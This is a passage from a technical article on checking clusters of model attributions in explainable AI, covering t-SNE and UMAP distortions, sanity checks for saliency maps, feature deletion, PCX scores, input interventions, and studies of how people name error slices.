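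When set to three clusters, IMACS put a cluster almost entirely of watermarks at the top. The first model's average attribution for this cluster was close to zero, while the second model's was its highest for any cluster, above those showing parts of the sunflowers. When the researchers split another cluster by type of error, watermarks were common among the pictures the second model wrongly labelled "sunflower".

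The attributions and the drop in accuracy indicate the same fault, which is stronger evidence than a heatmap alone. This is an easy case, though, because the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the watermark looks the same wherever it appears and unlike any flower, so a network trained on ImageNet can readily group its copies. In a check with an untrained model, the average attributions were close to zero in every cluster, so the display at least doesn't show learned preferences where there are none.

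A harder case used unaltered satellite images. A model trained on European land-use images scored 93.3% on its own test set but only 38.7% on American images. IMACS showed that the model gave high attributions to greenery for the class "residential". Almost all of the top-ranked segments came from images the model had misclassified as residential.

The thumbnails can mislead users about how common something is. IMACS samples equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, so half of the sampled pictures are errors even if the model rarely makes any. Cutting out segments also removes their position, so a user would not notice that a model always relies on the same corner of the image.

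### How t-SNE and UMAP build a map

In interviews about SUBPLEX, some data scientists asked where the axes of the scatterplot were. The plot has no meaningful axes. A projection method is only meant to arrange the points so that their closeness reflects their closeness in the original data, and it can't do this for all of them at once.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how the most popular method works. For each point i, t-SNE calculates how likely each other point j is to be its neighbour:

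P(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

Here x_i is the attribution of prediction i, and σ_i sets how far its neighbourhood reaches. Suppose a point has only two neighbours, at distances 1 and 2, and σ_i is 1. Their terms are 0.61 and 0.14, so the nearer one gets 82% of the total and the farther one 18%.

The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. The software then adjusts σ_i for each point until the spread of its probabilities matches that number. It averages P(j|i) and P(i|j) and divides by the number of points to get one affinity, P_ij, for each pair.

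On the map, where point i has the position y_i, t-SNE calculates affinities with a different formula:

Q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

It then moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities:

Σ_ij P_ij · log(P_ij / Q_ij)

The process stops at an arrangement that no small move can improve. There may be many such arrangements, and which one the user sees depends on where the points started.

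UMAP works similarly. It links each point to its k nearest neighbours, weights the links, and looks for a layout whose own weighted links match these as closely as possible (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*). The graph of links does not include distances to points beyond the k nearest.

### Why distances, sizes and gaps can mislead

The distance between two clusters on a t-SNE map means little, because the method gives almost no weight to distances between far-apart points. With σ at 1, the exponential term for a point at distance 5 is about 0.000004, and at distance 10 it is many orders of magnitude smaller. P_ij multiplies each logarithm in the mismatch formula, so such a pair contributes almost nothing whether its true distance is 5 or 10. An analyst therefore can't conclude that two strategies are similar just because their clusters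 are close together on the map.

The size of a cluster is no more reliable. If two groups are far apart and identical except that one is ten times as spread out, the software gives the points in the wide group a σ ten times as large to reach the same perplexity. The affinities within the two groups then come out the same, and the groups could look equally compact on the map. Applicants whom a model rejects for exactly the same reason would then look just like applicants whom it rejects for reasons that vary a good deal.

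The gaps between clusters can mislead in two ways, and they may be the feature readers are most tempted to interpret. First, affinity falls off much more slowly with distance in the map formula than in the original one. For example, with σ at 1 throughout, a pair of points at distance 1 has about 1,800 times the affinity of a pair at distance 4. If the first pair is also 1 apart on the map, the second would have to be 60 apart to match that ratio exactly. The actual map falls short of this because small affinities carry little weight, but the difference between the formulas still tends to widen the gaps.

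Second, adding a constant to all the squared distances doesn't change t-SNE's shares, because the constant becomes a common factor in the numerator and denominator and cancels. In the example with neighbours at distances of 1 and 2, the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 99 makes them 100 and 103, so the distances become 10 and 10.15, but the shares are still 82% and 18%.

Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that a map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. They measure separation by the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group, and runs from −1 to 1. If all distances are 1 within groups and 2 between them, the score is 0.5. Adding 99 to the squared distances lowers the score to about 0.015 but leaves the t-SNE map unchanged. They also made a weakly separated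 version of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the t-SNE maps of the two datasets were practically indistinguishable. UMAP doesn't have exactly this property, but its maps of the two datasets also looked much alike.

A method that ignores a constant added to every squared distance may reveal groups that noise would otherwise hide, because random noise spread over hundreds of pixels adds roughly the same amount to each squared distance. The constructed data also had the same order of neighbours as the original. The clusters on such a map may therefore be real, but the map doesn't show whether the difference between them is large or trivial.

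Jeon and colleagues similarly conclude, from earlier benchmarks and user studies, that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding clusters, outliers and a point's neighbours. The two methods are not suitable for comparing distances or densities, or for judging how well separated known classes are.

Bergam and colleagues reach a different conclusion about outliers. They prove that a t-SNE map of a large dataset can never place a point farther from the rest than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, however extreme the point is in the data. In practice, the distance rarely exceeded 0.2 times the diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent transactions in with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. Users can evidently spot the outliers that a map shows, but a map without outliers is poor evidence that the data contain none.

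This matters for rare strategies, which have the same problem here as in a nearest-neighbour graph. At a perplexity of 30, a common default, each point in a group of eight also has neighbours outside the group, which draw the group towards them. The horse islands were big enough to stand out, but a smaller group could have merged into the main cloud.

Misreadings of this kind are common among professionals. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 visual analytics papers and found that 44% gave no reason for their choice of projection. In interviews, they traced the misuse mostly to limited knowledge of the methods, and several researchers regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that scientists in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple linear projections such as PCA much more often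 than t-SNE and UMAP. But they often use the maps both to look for hypotheses and to confirm them, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations.

### Separation by design in SUBPLEX

By default, SUBPLEX makes its map with LAMP, which is faster than t-SNE and UMAP and lets the user recompute the map while working. LAMP first places a few control points, which SUBPLEX picks at random from each k-means group, and then positions all the other points relative to them. Each point has a weight for each control point, and the larger the weight, the closer together LAMP places the two.

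Chan and colleagues changed this procedure to make the groups easier to see. They shrink the distances between control points of the same group by 30% before placing them, and they raise the weights between a point and the control points of its own group by 30%. If control points were on average 1.0 apart within a group and 1.1 apart between groups, few people would see any groups in the layout. Shrinking the distances within groups to 0.7 raises the ratio of between-group to within-group distance from 1.1 to almost 1.6, and the extra weights then pull the remaining points towards their own group's control points.

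The colours on the map and the gaps between them therefore come from the same k-means labels. They would agree to some degree for any labels, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the groups are real, though a user may think it does. k-means always returns as many groups as the user asks for, even when the data has no distinct groups. Chan and colleagues compared their map with t-SNE and a classical distance-preserving method, and all three showed the same three groups. The test data contained three groups, so the comparison doesn't show how much separation the adjustments would add to data without any.

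The adjustment is defensible if users use the map only to choose a group, then read that group's bars and histograms. It does more harm when they brush a new group on the map, because the layout already favours the existing groups.

### Rules for reading a map

An analyst should compute the groups from the attributions, or from a PCA of them, and use the map only to display the result. SUBPLEX does this at first, but not when the user redraws a group by hand. In StrategyAtlas and the horse example, the user finds the groups on the map, so the analyst has to check them afterwards. The analyst can calculate from the original attributions whether the members of an island are closer to each other than to all the other points. If they are separated only on the map, the analyst should not count them as a strategy.

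The analyst should also draw the map several times, with different starting points and different values of the perplexity or of UMAP's number of neighbours. An island that appears at only one setting is suspect. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the maps are extremely stable but fit noise. Repeating the projection would not reveal that a stable map fits noise, so the paper also explores perturbing the data slightly before each projection, as well as combining many projections by taking their median.

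A plain PCA map is a useful companion because it tends to preserve extreme outliers. When Bergam and colleagues added one point at the centre of 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but not from the PCA map. Jeon and colleagues point to newer methods, such as densMAP and UMATO, that better preserve distances between clusters. To judge how reliable a t-SNE or UMAP map is, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, extend the map from the plotted points to the whole input space by leaving points out. None of these replaces a test on the model, and *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises users never to take what they find on a UMAP map at face value without validating it experimentally.

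Finally, the analyst should inspect members at the edge of a group as well as at its centre, because tools tend to emphasize the clearest cases. SUBPLEX marks each group's most central point with a clickable square, and IMACS starts each row with the segments that the model weighted most. The analyst should use the original attributions to find the edge, because the layout can place a point at the edge of a visible cluster by accident.

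The new applicant in the loan example is such a case. Their attributions lay closest to those of E and F, but more than a third of their score came from income. A reviewer who opened only E and F would conclude that the model rejects everyone in the group because of their postcode. If many members near the edge are like this, the analyst should split the group or describe it more cautiously.

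## Checking the groups without human participants

An analyst needs only computation and experiments on the model to test whether the groups are stable and whether the model uses what they show. Neither test involves the people who read the display.

### Clustering other samples of the data

The simplest test of stability is to leave out some of the data, cluster the rest and compare the new clusters with the original ones. Clustering algorithms number their clusters arbitrarily, so the analyst has to match the clusters of the two runs first. In the loan example, the prototype of the income group is the mean of A and B, (0.675, 0.125, 0). Suppose the analyst leaves out B and the second run lists the postcode group first. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the analyst compares the prototypes listed first in each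 run, their similarity is only 0.11, which looks like a complete change. The similarity of the two income prototypes is 0.999.

When there are many clusters, the Hungarian method finds the one-to-one matching with the lowest total mismatch. Dreyer and colleagues use it to measure the stability of PCX. They compute five prototypes on each subset of a tenfold split, match the prototypes across subsets, and take the cosine similarity of the matched pairs. If each subset leaves out a different tenth of the data, any two subsets share eight ninths of their members, so the score only measures stability under small changes in the sample. Comparing prototypes from two disjoint halves of the data would be a stricter test.

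Prototypes can stay in place while individual predictions move from group to group. To detect this, the analyst can take every pair of predictions and count how often the two runs agree on whether the pair belongs in the same group. But this count can hide the loss of a rare strategy. Suppose one run separates 8 predictions from the other 992, and the next run puts all 1,000 in one group. The runs disagree about 8 × 992 = 7,936 pairs out of 499,500, so they agree on 98.4% of pairs even though the rare group has vanished. It is therefore better to report agreement for each group separately.

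### Changing the settings, the attributions and the input to the clustering

Groups should also persist under reasonable changes to the settings. Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank their heatmaps to 20 by 20 cells, and got qualitatively the same results with grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50. Weighting the links between neighbours by distance also changed little. The number of groups was less certain, because the eigenvalues for the older model's "horse" heatmaps had clear gaps after both the third and the fourth, so either three or four groups could be justified. The analyst can then compute both versions. If the fourth group only splits one of the three, the other two are safe to interpret, but if all the groups change, none of them is safe to interpret.

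Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, changed the attribution method for a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. They got similar results with several variants of LRP and with deep Taylor decomposition. These methods are closely related, since deep Taylor decomposition is the theory behind LRP, so agreement with a method that works differently, such as one that perturbs the input, would be stronger evidence. They also tried seven clustering algorithms and kept the ones that gave the best results on their data. This is a sensible way to find groups worth investigating, but it doesn't test whether the groups are stable, because an analyst who tries enough algorithms will probably find one that gives tidy groups.

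The paper's main contribution is GEBI, a method that clusters heatmaps together with their pictures. The aim is to separate features that produce similar heatmaps, such as an odd structure at the lower edge of a lesion and a ruler at the bottom of the photograph. GEBI uses the Isomap method to compress each picture to 10 numbers and each heatmap to 20, then clusters the combined lists of 30.

Mikołajczyk and colleagues then compared the alternatives, always with four clusters and the same random seed. Shrunken heatmaps, as in SpRAy, gave two main clusters and two small ones with 14 and 4 members. Shrunken pictures gave one main cluster, one with 10 members, one with a single member, and one that was empty. After compression with Isomap, the heatmaps formed four clusters of similar size, but photographs with black frames, which some skin cameras produce, appeared in all of them. The compressed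 pictures clustered mostly by colour. Only the combination of pictures and heatmaps put most of the black frames in one cluster, and it put many of the photographs with rulers in another.

The groups therefore depend heavily on what the analyst clusters, even with the same model and photographs. The combined clusters aren't necessarily the right ones, because photographs with black frames look alike and could be grouped together even if the network ignored the frames. A GEBI cluster is evidence of a decision strategy only if a further test shows that the model uses what the photographs in the cluster have in common.

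### Comparing with shuffled attributions and untrained models

An algorithm such as k-means returns groups for any data, so the analyst needs to know how distinct the groups would look by chance. The analyst can estimate this by shuffling each feature's attributions among the predictions and clustering again. Shuffling keeps each feature's attribution values but breaks up the combinations that define a strategy. If the original groups are no more compact or better separated than the shuffled ones, the analyst has no reason to interpret them.

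This baseline is easy to beat, though. In the loan example, shuffling could create an applicant with contributions of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.70, which add up to 2.15 although every rejection score was 0.80. Shuffling the pixels of heatmaps also destroys their smoothness, so the real heatmaps would look more orderly even if the model had only one strategy. A stricter baseline draws artificial attributions from a single Gaussian distribution with the same means and covariances as the real ones. This keeps the correlations between features but creates no separate groups.

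Groups can also reflect the images or the network's structure rather than anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this for attribution methods. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on randomly permuted labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. An attribution method that gives much the same heatmaps for both networks being compared can't help anyone debug the model.

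Plain gradients, which measure how the score responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, and its heatmaps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised.

After randomisation, methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value still produced heatmaps that showed the outline of the object, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled. The multiplication explains the outline. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the black background has the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit stands out even if the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues list the ε-rule of LRP among the methods that approximate this product. Clustering such heatmaps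 with SpRAy could therefore group digits by shape even if the network had learned nothing. The risk is greatest if the analyst discards the signs, as many heatmap displays do.

Later work has qualified these results. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that for some methods the similarity measures detected a difference between heatmaps that looked nearly the same. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound the tests. It used pictures containing two objects and trained a separate model to classify each one. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the object that determined the label, and both it and plain gradients passed. The paper still accepts that an explanation has to depend on the model. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the tests that starts randomising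 from the output layer.

Passing the randomisation test also proves little by itself. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would pass, because its heatmaps would never resemble each other. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its highlighted regions are what the model sees. The low similarity shows that the heatmaps depend on the weights, but they could still highlight the wrong regions.

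An analyst can extend the test from heatmaps to groups by clustering the randomised network's attributions and comparing the clusters with those from the trained network. If the same groups appear in both, they do not come from what the network learned. The opposite test is to plant a feature and see whether a group forms around it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* did this with coloured digits, and the data split clearly for the models that had learned the planted colour.

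### Deleting the features that a group shows

Feature deletion tests whether the model uses the features that an explanation ranks as important. The analyst removes the features in order of importance, usually by setting them to a neutral value, and records how far the score has fallen after each step. If applicant E's contributions of 0.05 from income, 0.05 from missed payments and 0.70 from the postcode are exactly right, deleting the postcode first and then the other two produces total drops of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, which average 0.75. An explanation that wrongly ranked the postcode last would produce total drops of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, which average 0.32. A larger average, or equivalently a larger area under the curve of drops, indicates a more faithful explanation.

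To test a group, the analyst should delete the features highlighted in the group's prototype rather than those in each member's own attribution. It also helps to delete the same features for predictions outside the group. If the postcode defines the strategy for E and F, deleting it should sharply lower their scores and leave those of A to D unchanged. A feature that matters equally for all predictions may be important to the model, but it doesn't distinguish one strategy from another.

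Deleting a feature can overstate or understate how much the model relies on it. A picture with a grey patch in it, or a network with a channel switched off, may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the input is strange. The score may also stay the same even though the model uses the feature. For example, if a model rejects anyone who has either a low income or missed payments, and an applicant has both, deleting only one of them doesn't change the result.

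### The five scores of PCX

Dreyer and colleagues evaluate PCX's prototypes with five scores, including faithfulness, stability and sparseness. To test faithfulness, they switch off the channels that have the highest relevance in the nearest prototype and measure how much the class score falls. Stability measures how similar matched prototypes are across subsets of the data. Sparseness is high if a prototype's relevance is concentrated in a few channels, which makes the prototype easier to read.

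Coverage measures how well the prototypes separate known groups. Dreyer and colleagues pool pictures from eight classes of one animal family, such as eight kinds of cat, compute eight prototypes without using the class labels, and count how many new pictures go to the right one. Guessing would give 12.5%. Outlier detection measures how well the same prototypes distinguish pictures of these eight classes from pictures of five others in the family, with 50 as chance. The scores for VGG-16, averaged over its layers, are as follows:

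| What PCX clusters | Faithfulness | Stability | Sparseness | Coverage | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP relevances (ε-rule) | 12.2 | 91.7 | 37.1 | 56.4 | 70.9 |
| LRP relevances (a mixture of rules) | 12.6 | 98.1 | 21.0 | 42.3 | 65.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 12.0 | 98.7 | 31.1 | 43.6 | 66.2 |
| Maximum activations | 11.9 | 99.3 | 7.1 | 27.5 | 54.3 |
| Mean activations | 11.1 | 98.7 | 11.4 | 24.8 | 55.8 |

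Mean activations give more stable prototypes than LRP relevances with the ε-rule (98.7 against 91.7), but their coverage is much lower (24.8 against 56.4). An analyst who chose by stability alone would get groups that barely separate the animals.

Low sparseness may explain part of this. If every prototype spreads its weight almost evenly over the channels, all prototypes point in nearly the same direction, and matching them gives a high similarity whether or not the groups are real. For example, the cosine similarity is 0.97 between (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), but only 0.26 between (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Analysts should therefore also report the similarity between different groups in the same run, because a stability of 98.7 means little if unrelated prototypes score 95.

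Guided backpropagation is another reason to be cautious about stability scores, since it scores 98.7 here but failed the original sanity checks. The two results are not strictly comparable, because those checks used pixel heatmaps rather than channel relevances. Still, a method that largely ignores the model's weights can easily produce the same result on every sample.

Stability and coverage do not always conflict. On another network, EfficientNet, LRP relevances with the ε-rule score higher than mean activations on both, with 96.1 against 92.8 for stability and 71.3 against 36.1 for coverage. The faithfulness scores on VGG-16 are similar across the methods, so they give limited help in choosing one.

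The coverage score also has a weakness as evidence about strategies, because the network learned to tell the animal classes apart, which probably makes them easier to separate than two strategies within one class. Each relevance vector also explains the score of a particular class, and this alone tends to separate the classes, an effect that activations lack. A coverage of 56.4 therefore doesn't mean that PCX would recover 56% of hidden strategies.

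Raising the number of prototypes per class lowers stability but improves coverage, sparseness and outlier detection. Faithfulness hardly changes with the number of prototypes when Dreyer and colleagues delete all the channels in turn, but it rises when they delete only the top 10%, presumably because with more prototypes the nearest one is closer to the individual picture and gives a better ranking of its top channels. No single number of prototypes is best on every score, so an analyst who adds prototypes to find rare accidental features should test each group on the model.

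### Intervening on the input

A direct intervention changes only the feature the analyst suspects and keeps the rest of the input realistic. The clearest example is Lapuschkin and colleagues' test of the copyright tag, or source tag. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the older model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it into a picture of a car, the model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Cutting the tag out also removed the positive relevance at its position and left the rest of the heatmap unchanged.

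Cutting the tag shows that the model needed it to recognise that horse, and pasting it into a picture with no horse shows that the tag can produce the answer "horse". The deep network's decision hardly changed, so the edit itself had not spoiled the picture.

The paper illustrates these edits with only a few pictures, and the car stood on a green meadow, which may have contributed to the "horse" answer. The meadow was not enough by itself, since the model did not answer "horse" without the tag, but a car on a city street would have been a harder test. Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared unedited test pictures with and without a tag, and the older model found considerably more of the horses in those with one. That comparison covers the whole test set, but the pictures may differ in other ways besides the tag. The edits can rule out such differences in a few cases, so the two kinds of evidence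 support each other.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested more systematically how the deep network used the margins of pictures to recognise aeroplanes. They filled the margins in several ways and averaged the results over all the aeroplane pictures. Compared with copies of the border pixels, a uniform sky blue lowered the "aeroplane" score less than a random uniform colour, which lowered it less than random noise. This is consistent with the network using plain, sky-like margins as evidence of an aeroplane.

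They repeated the test on pictures without aeroplanes. Plain margins of a fitting colour raised the "aeroplane" score, while margins filled with noise or mirrored image content lowered it. The rise was larger for about 3,800 landscape pictures, which need filling at the top and bottom, than for about 900 portrait pictures, which need it at the sides. The heatmaps for aeroplanes had also shown the strongest relevance at the top and bottom. Damage to the pictures would not easily explain all these results.

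Removing an artefact cleanly is often difficult, so Mikołajczyk and colleagues inserted artefacts instead. From their clusters, they suspected that the skin lesion network used both black frames and rulers. They added each separately to 884 photographs and, for comparison, did the same with red circles, which do not occur in the data. On benign lesions, a frame changed the network's output by 32.0 percentage points on average, a ruler by 1.2 and a red circle by 1.5. On malignant lesions, the changes were 30.8, 2.2 and 2.3. Adding frames increased the number of benign lesions classified as malignant from 31 to 228.

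The clustering suggested that the network relied on black frames and rulers, but the intervention confirmed this only for the frames. On average, a ruler affected the network no more than a red circle, a mark the researchers had made up, although in individual cases it changed the output by up to 22 points. The circle is an imperfect control for the frame because it covers much less of the picture. A frame of the same size in an unfamiliar colour would have shown whether the network responds to black frames in particular or to any large border.

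Inserting frames also doesn't show how much the network relied on the frames already in the data. To find that out, the analyst would have to remove the frames from the photographs in the frame cluster, for example by cropping, and crop other photographs the same way for comparison.

### What remains unknown about the reader

A set of groups could pass all of these tests and still mislead the people who look at it. The group for aeroplane margins, for example, reappears as a cluster of heatmaps, and the interventions confirm that the network uses the margins. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the network does not mainly depend on the margins to recognise aeroplanes, but a reader could easily conclude that it does, and that it would fail on a picture without them. None of the tests would reveal that the reader had overestimated how much the margins matter.

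The scores also don't measure what a reader can do with a prototype. PCX's coverage measures how often a formula assigns a new picture to the right group, using hundreds of relevance values. A person sees a few example pictures and heatmaps, and may pick out a different feature or miss the relevant one. The skin lesion researchers knew the method and the data well, but they still suspected the rulers as well as the frames. Tests on the model can't show how often other readers would make such a mistake, or whether they would predict the network's next answer better than people who had never seen the clusters.

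## Naming a group and testing the name

SpRAy returned four sets of heatmaps for the class "horse", without descriptions. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at each set and wrote the descriptions themselves, such as "detect wooden hurdles and other contextual elements of horseback riding". They then stated that SpRAy had summarised the classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". This is true of the clustering but not of the cluster names, which are what most readers will remember. A cluster name is a person's or language model's description of what the cluster's members have in common.

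A heatmap shows where the relevance lies, but a name usually describes more than that. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that had learned to play the video game Pinball. After long training, its heatmaps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and ignored the flippers. From the heatmaps alone, an analyst might have named the strategy "aims at the switches". The researchers had to look at the games behind these heatmaps to see that the network moved the ball close to a switch without using the flippers, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. "Nudges the table" is a much better name, but it describes a sequence of moves, which no single heatmap shows.

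### How names go wrong

A name can fit most of a group's members without identifying the cause of the model's decisions. In the loan example, the model rejected E and F mainly for their postcode. If both were under 25, a reviewer reading their applications might name the group "young applicants", although the model never receives anyone's age. Mikołajczyk and colleagues nearly made this mistake with their skin lesion photographs, where rulers stood out in one cluster but had little average effect on the network.

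A name can also fit predictions outside the group. Suppose C, whom the model rejected for missed payments, also earns little. The name "low income", given to the group of A and B, then fits C too, and a reader who relies on it will expect the wrong reason for C's rejection. "Horse and rider" probably has the same weakness. The pictures with copyright tags also show horses, presumably many with riders, but the classifier relied on the tag. Names that describe what is in the pictures, rather than what the model relies on, often fit more than one strategy.

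Some names merge two causes. "Wooden hurdles and other contextual elements" would fit a classifier that relied on hurdles in some pictures and on the sand of the riding arena in others, so removing the hurdles would change only some of the predictions. In early pilots for *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, people often merged groups openly, with descriptions such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The researchers then told participants to describe only one group. If 15 pictures showed tennis rackets with dogs and 5 showed them with people, participants were to write "tennis rackets with dogs". Such names are easier to test, but they leave out some of the pictures, in this case the five with people.

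Finally, a name can reflect what the namer expected to find. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use heatmaps to explain game-playing programs, and found that the explanations were often unfalsifiable and could be highly subjective. In the game Breakout, good human players dig a tunnel through the side of the brick wall. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw relevance shift towards the tunnel during training and concluded that their network had learned this strategy. They may well be right, but relevance near the tunnel could also rise because the ball spends more time there, and someone who knows the strategy is likely to see it in the heatmaps. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heatmaps for exploration, then testing the resulting hypotheses by asking what would happen if the game were different.

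### An experiment on whether people's descriptions are true

*Where Does My Model Underperform?*, by Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, tested descriptions of this kind against a model's behaviour. The researchers trained an image network to detect 91 kinds of object in everyday photographs. They then ran two algorithms that search for slices, or error-prone subsets of the data. An error here means the network missed an object in the picture.

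Both algorithms take the model's errors into account when they cluster the pictures. Domino represents each picture with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, and clusters these representations together with the true labels and the predictions of the model under study. PlaneSpot uses the activations of that model's last hidden layer, together with the model's confidence. As a baseline, the researchers drew pictures at random from the model's errors.

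The study used five classes: airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli. Domino, PlaneSpot and the baseline each supplied four sets of pictures per class, for a total of 60 sets, 40 of them slices. The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Before each class, they saw 40 random pictures from it and the model's accuracy. They then saw the top 20 pictures of each set, with red borders around the model's errors. For each set, they described one group of pictures on which they believed the model did badly, marked the pictures that matched their description, and rated how hard it was to describe. Each student described 12 sets without knowing which method had produced them, and three students described each set, which gave 180 hypotheses in total.

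Johnson and colleagues define the performance gap of a hypothesis as

Gap(f, Φ) = accuracy of f on D − accuracy of f on Φ

where f is the model, D is the set of all pictures of the class and Φ is the set of pictures in D that match the description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was larger than 0.2. If a model detects 80% of all giraffes, for example, "giraffes with zebras" is correct only if the model detects fewer than 60% of the giraffes that appear with zebras.

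Nobody had labelled which pictures showed giraffes with zebras, so the researchers had to find them. They used CLIP to rank the pictures of the class by their similarity to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. Deciding what matched required written criteria even for simple descriptions. For "people feeding a giraffe", the picture had to include a person, with food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. The researchers checked their criteria against the pictures that the participant had marked, without knowing which method had produced the set. They left out 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching pictures for each, so the results cover the other 136.

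Of these 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The researchers used CLIP to find the test pictures, which may have favoured Domino because it also groups pictures by CLIP's representation.

The rates also depend on how the researchers chose the pictures. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views highest. The model detected the broccoli in 88% of the 100 pictures most similar to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli pictures. In the main analysis, the researchers therefore compared each group with 100 pictures that CLIP had also selected. They repeated the analysis with the whole class as the comparison. In a third version, they also changed the ranking, so that it favoured pictures that fitted the description better than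 they fitted the bare class name. The percentages of correct hypotheses were as follows:

| Pictures shown to participants | Main analysis | Compared with the whole class | Whole class and changed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35 | 20 | 48 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 41 | 67 |
| Domino | 73 | 53 | 89 |
| All | 51 | 37 | 68 |

The three methods rank in the same order in every column, and Domino beats random errors significantly in each. Domino therefore seems to help people form correct hypotheses. But the overall rate ranges from 37% to 68%, so an analyst can't learn from the study how often such descriptions are right in general.

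### A good fit is not evidence of a correct name

The slices were easier to describe than the random errors. On average, participants marked 12.9 of the 20 pictures as matching the description for Domino and 12.8 for PlaneSpot, compared with 8.8 for random errors. In many earlier evaluations, researchers stopped at this point and assumed that a coherent slice was useful.

But among the slices, the number of matching pictures hardly predicted whether a hypothesis was correct. The rank correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Of the slice hypotheses with at least 15 of 20 pictures matching, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all slice hypotheses.

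The way these algorithms select pictures probably explains this. Suppose a model misses 20 out of 200 giraffes standing near people. It detects the other 90%, but an algorithm that searches for errors could return only the 20 it missed. The label "giraffes near people" would fit every picture in that slice, even though the model usually detects such giraffes. No one could discover this from the slice alone, because it leaves out the 180 giraffes the model detected. One participant asked for a way to retrieve other pictures to check "how good my label (hypothesis) was".

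Participants also disagreed about what they saw. Two annotators judged whether descriptions of the same slice were equivalent, and a pair counted as equivalent if either annotator thought so. Even by this lenient standard, all three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices, including one they all described as "broccoli on pizza". For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions differed. The annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs that counted as equivalent.

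These results apply to strategy clusters only by inference, because SpRAy and PCX do not select a group's failures and leave out its successes. Their clusters can still omit relevant cases similarly. If a classifier relies on hurdles in 50 pictures but ignores them in 200 others that also contain hurdles, a cluster may include only the 50, and someone who names the cluster from its members won't learn about the other 200.

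Unlike a slice description, which identifies where a model does badly, a strategy name is a claim about what the model relies on. Strategy displays also usually add heatmaps, which may direct people to the right feature but may also make them too confident in the names they choose. The finding that people describe the same pictures differently probably carries over to strategy names, since it doesn't depend on how the algorithm chose the pictures. Domain experts might agree with each other more than students do, or notice different things.

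### Measuring agreement between judges

Judges can disagree even when they don't have to put what they see into words. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. These models compare a new recording with prototypes, which here are one-second stretches of real recordings, each assigned to a diagnosis. Seven final-year medical students judged the prototypes of two models in 20 cases. They first judged whether each prototype was a good example of the predicted diagnosis. They then saw it next to the new recording and judged whether the two matched convincingly.

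Song and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of pairs of judges who agree, averaged over items, and P_e is the share expected if judges answered at random in the overall proportions of yes and no. Seven judges form 21 pairs. If five answer yes and two answer no, ten pairs agree on yes and one pair agrees on no, so agreement on this item is 11/21, or 52%. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

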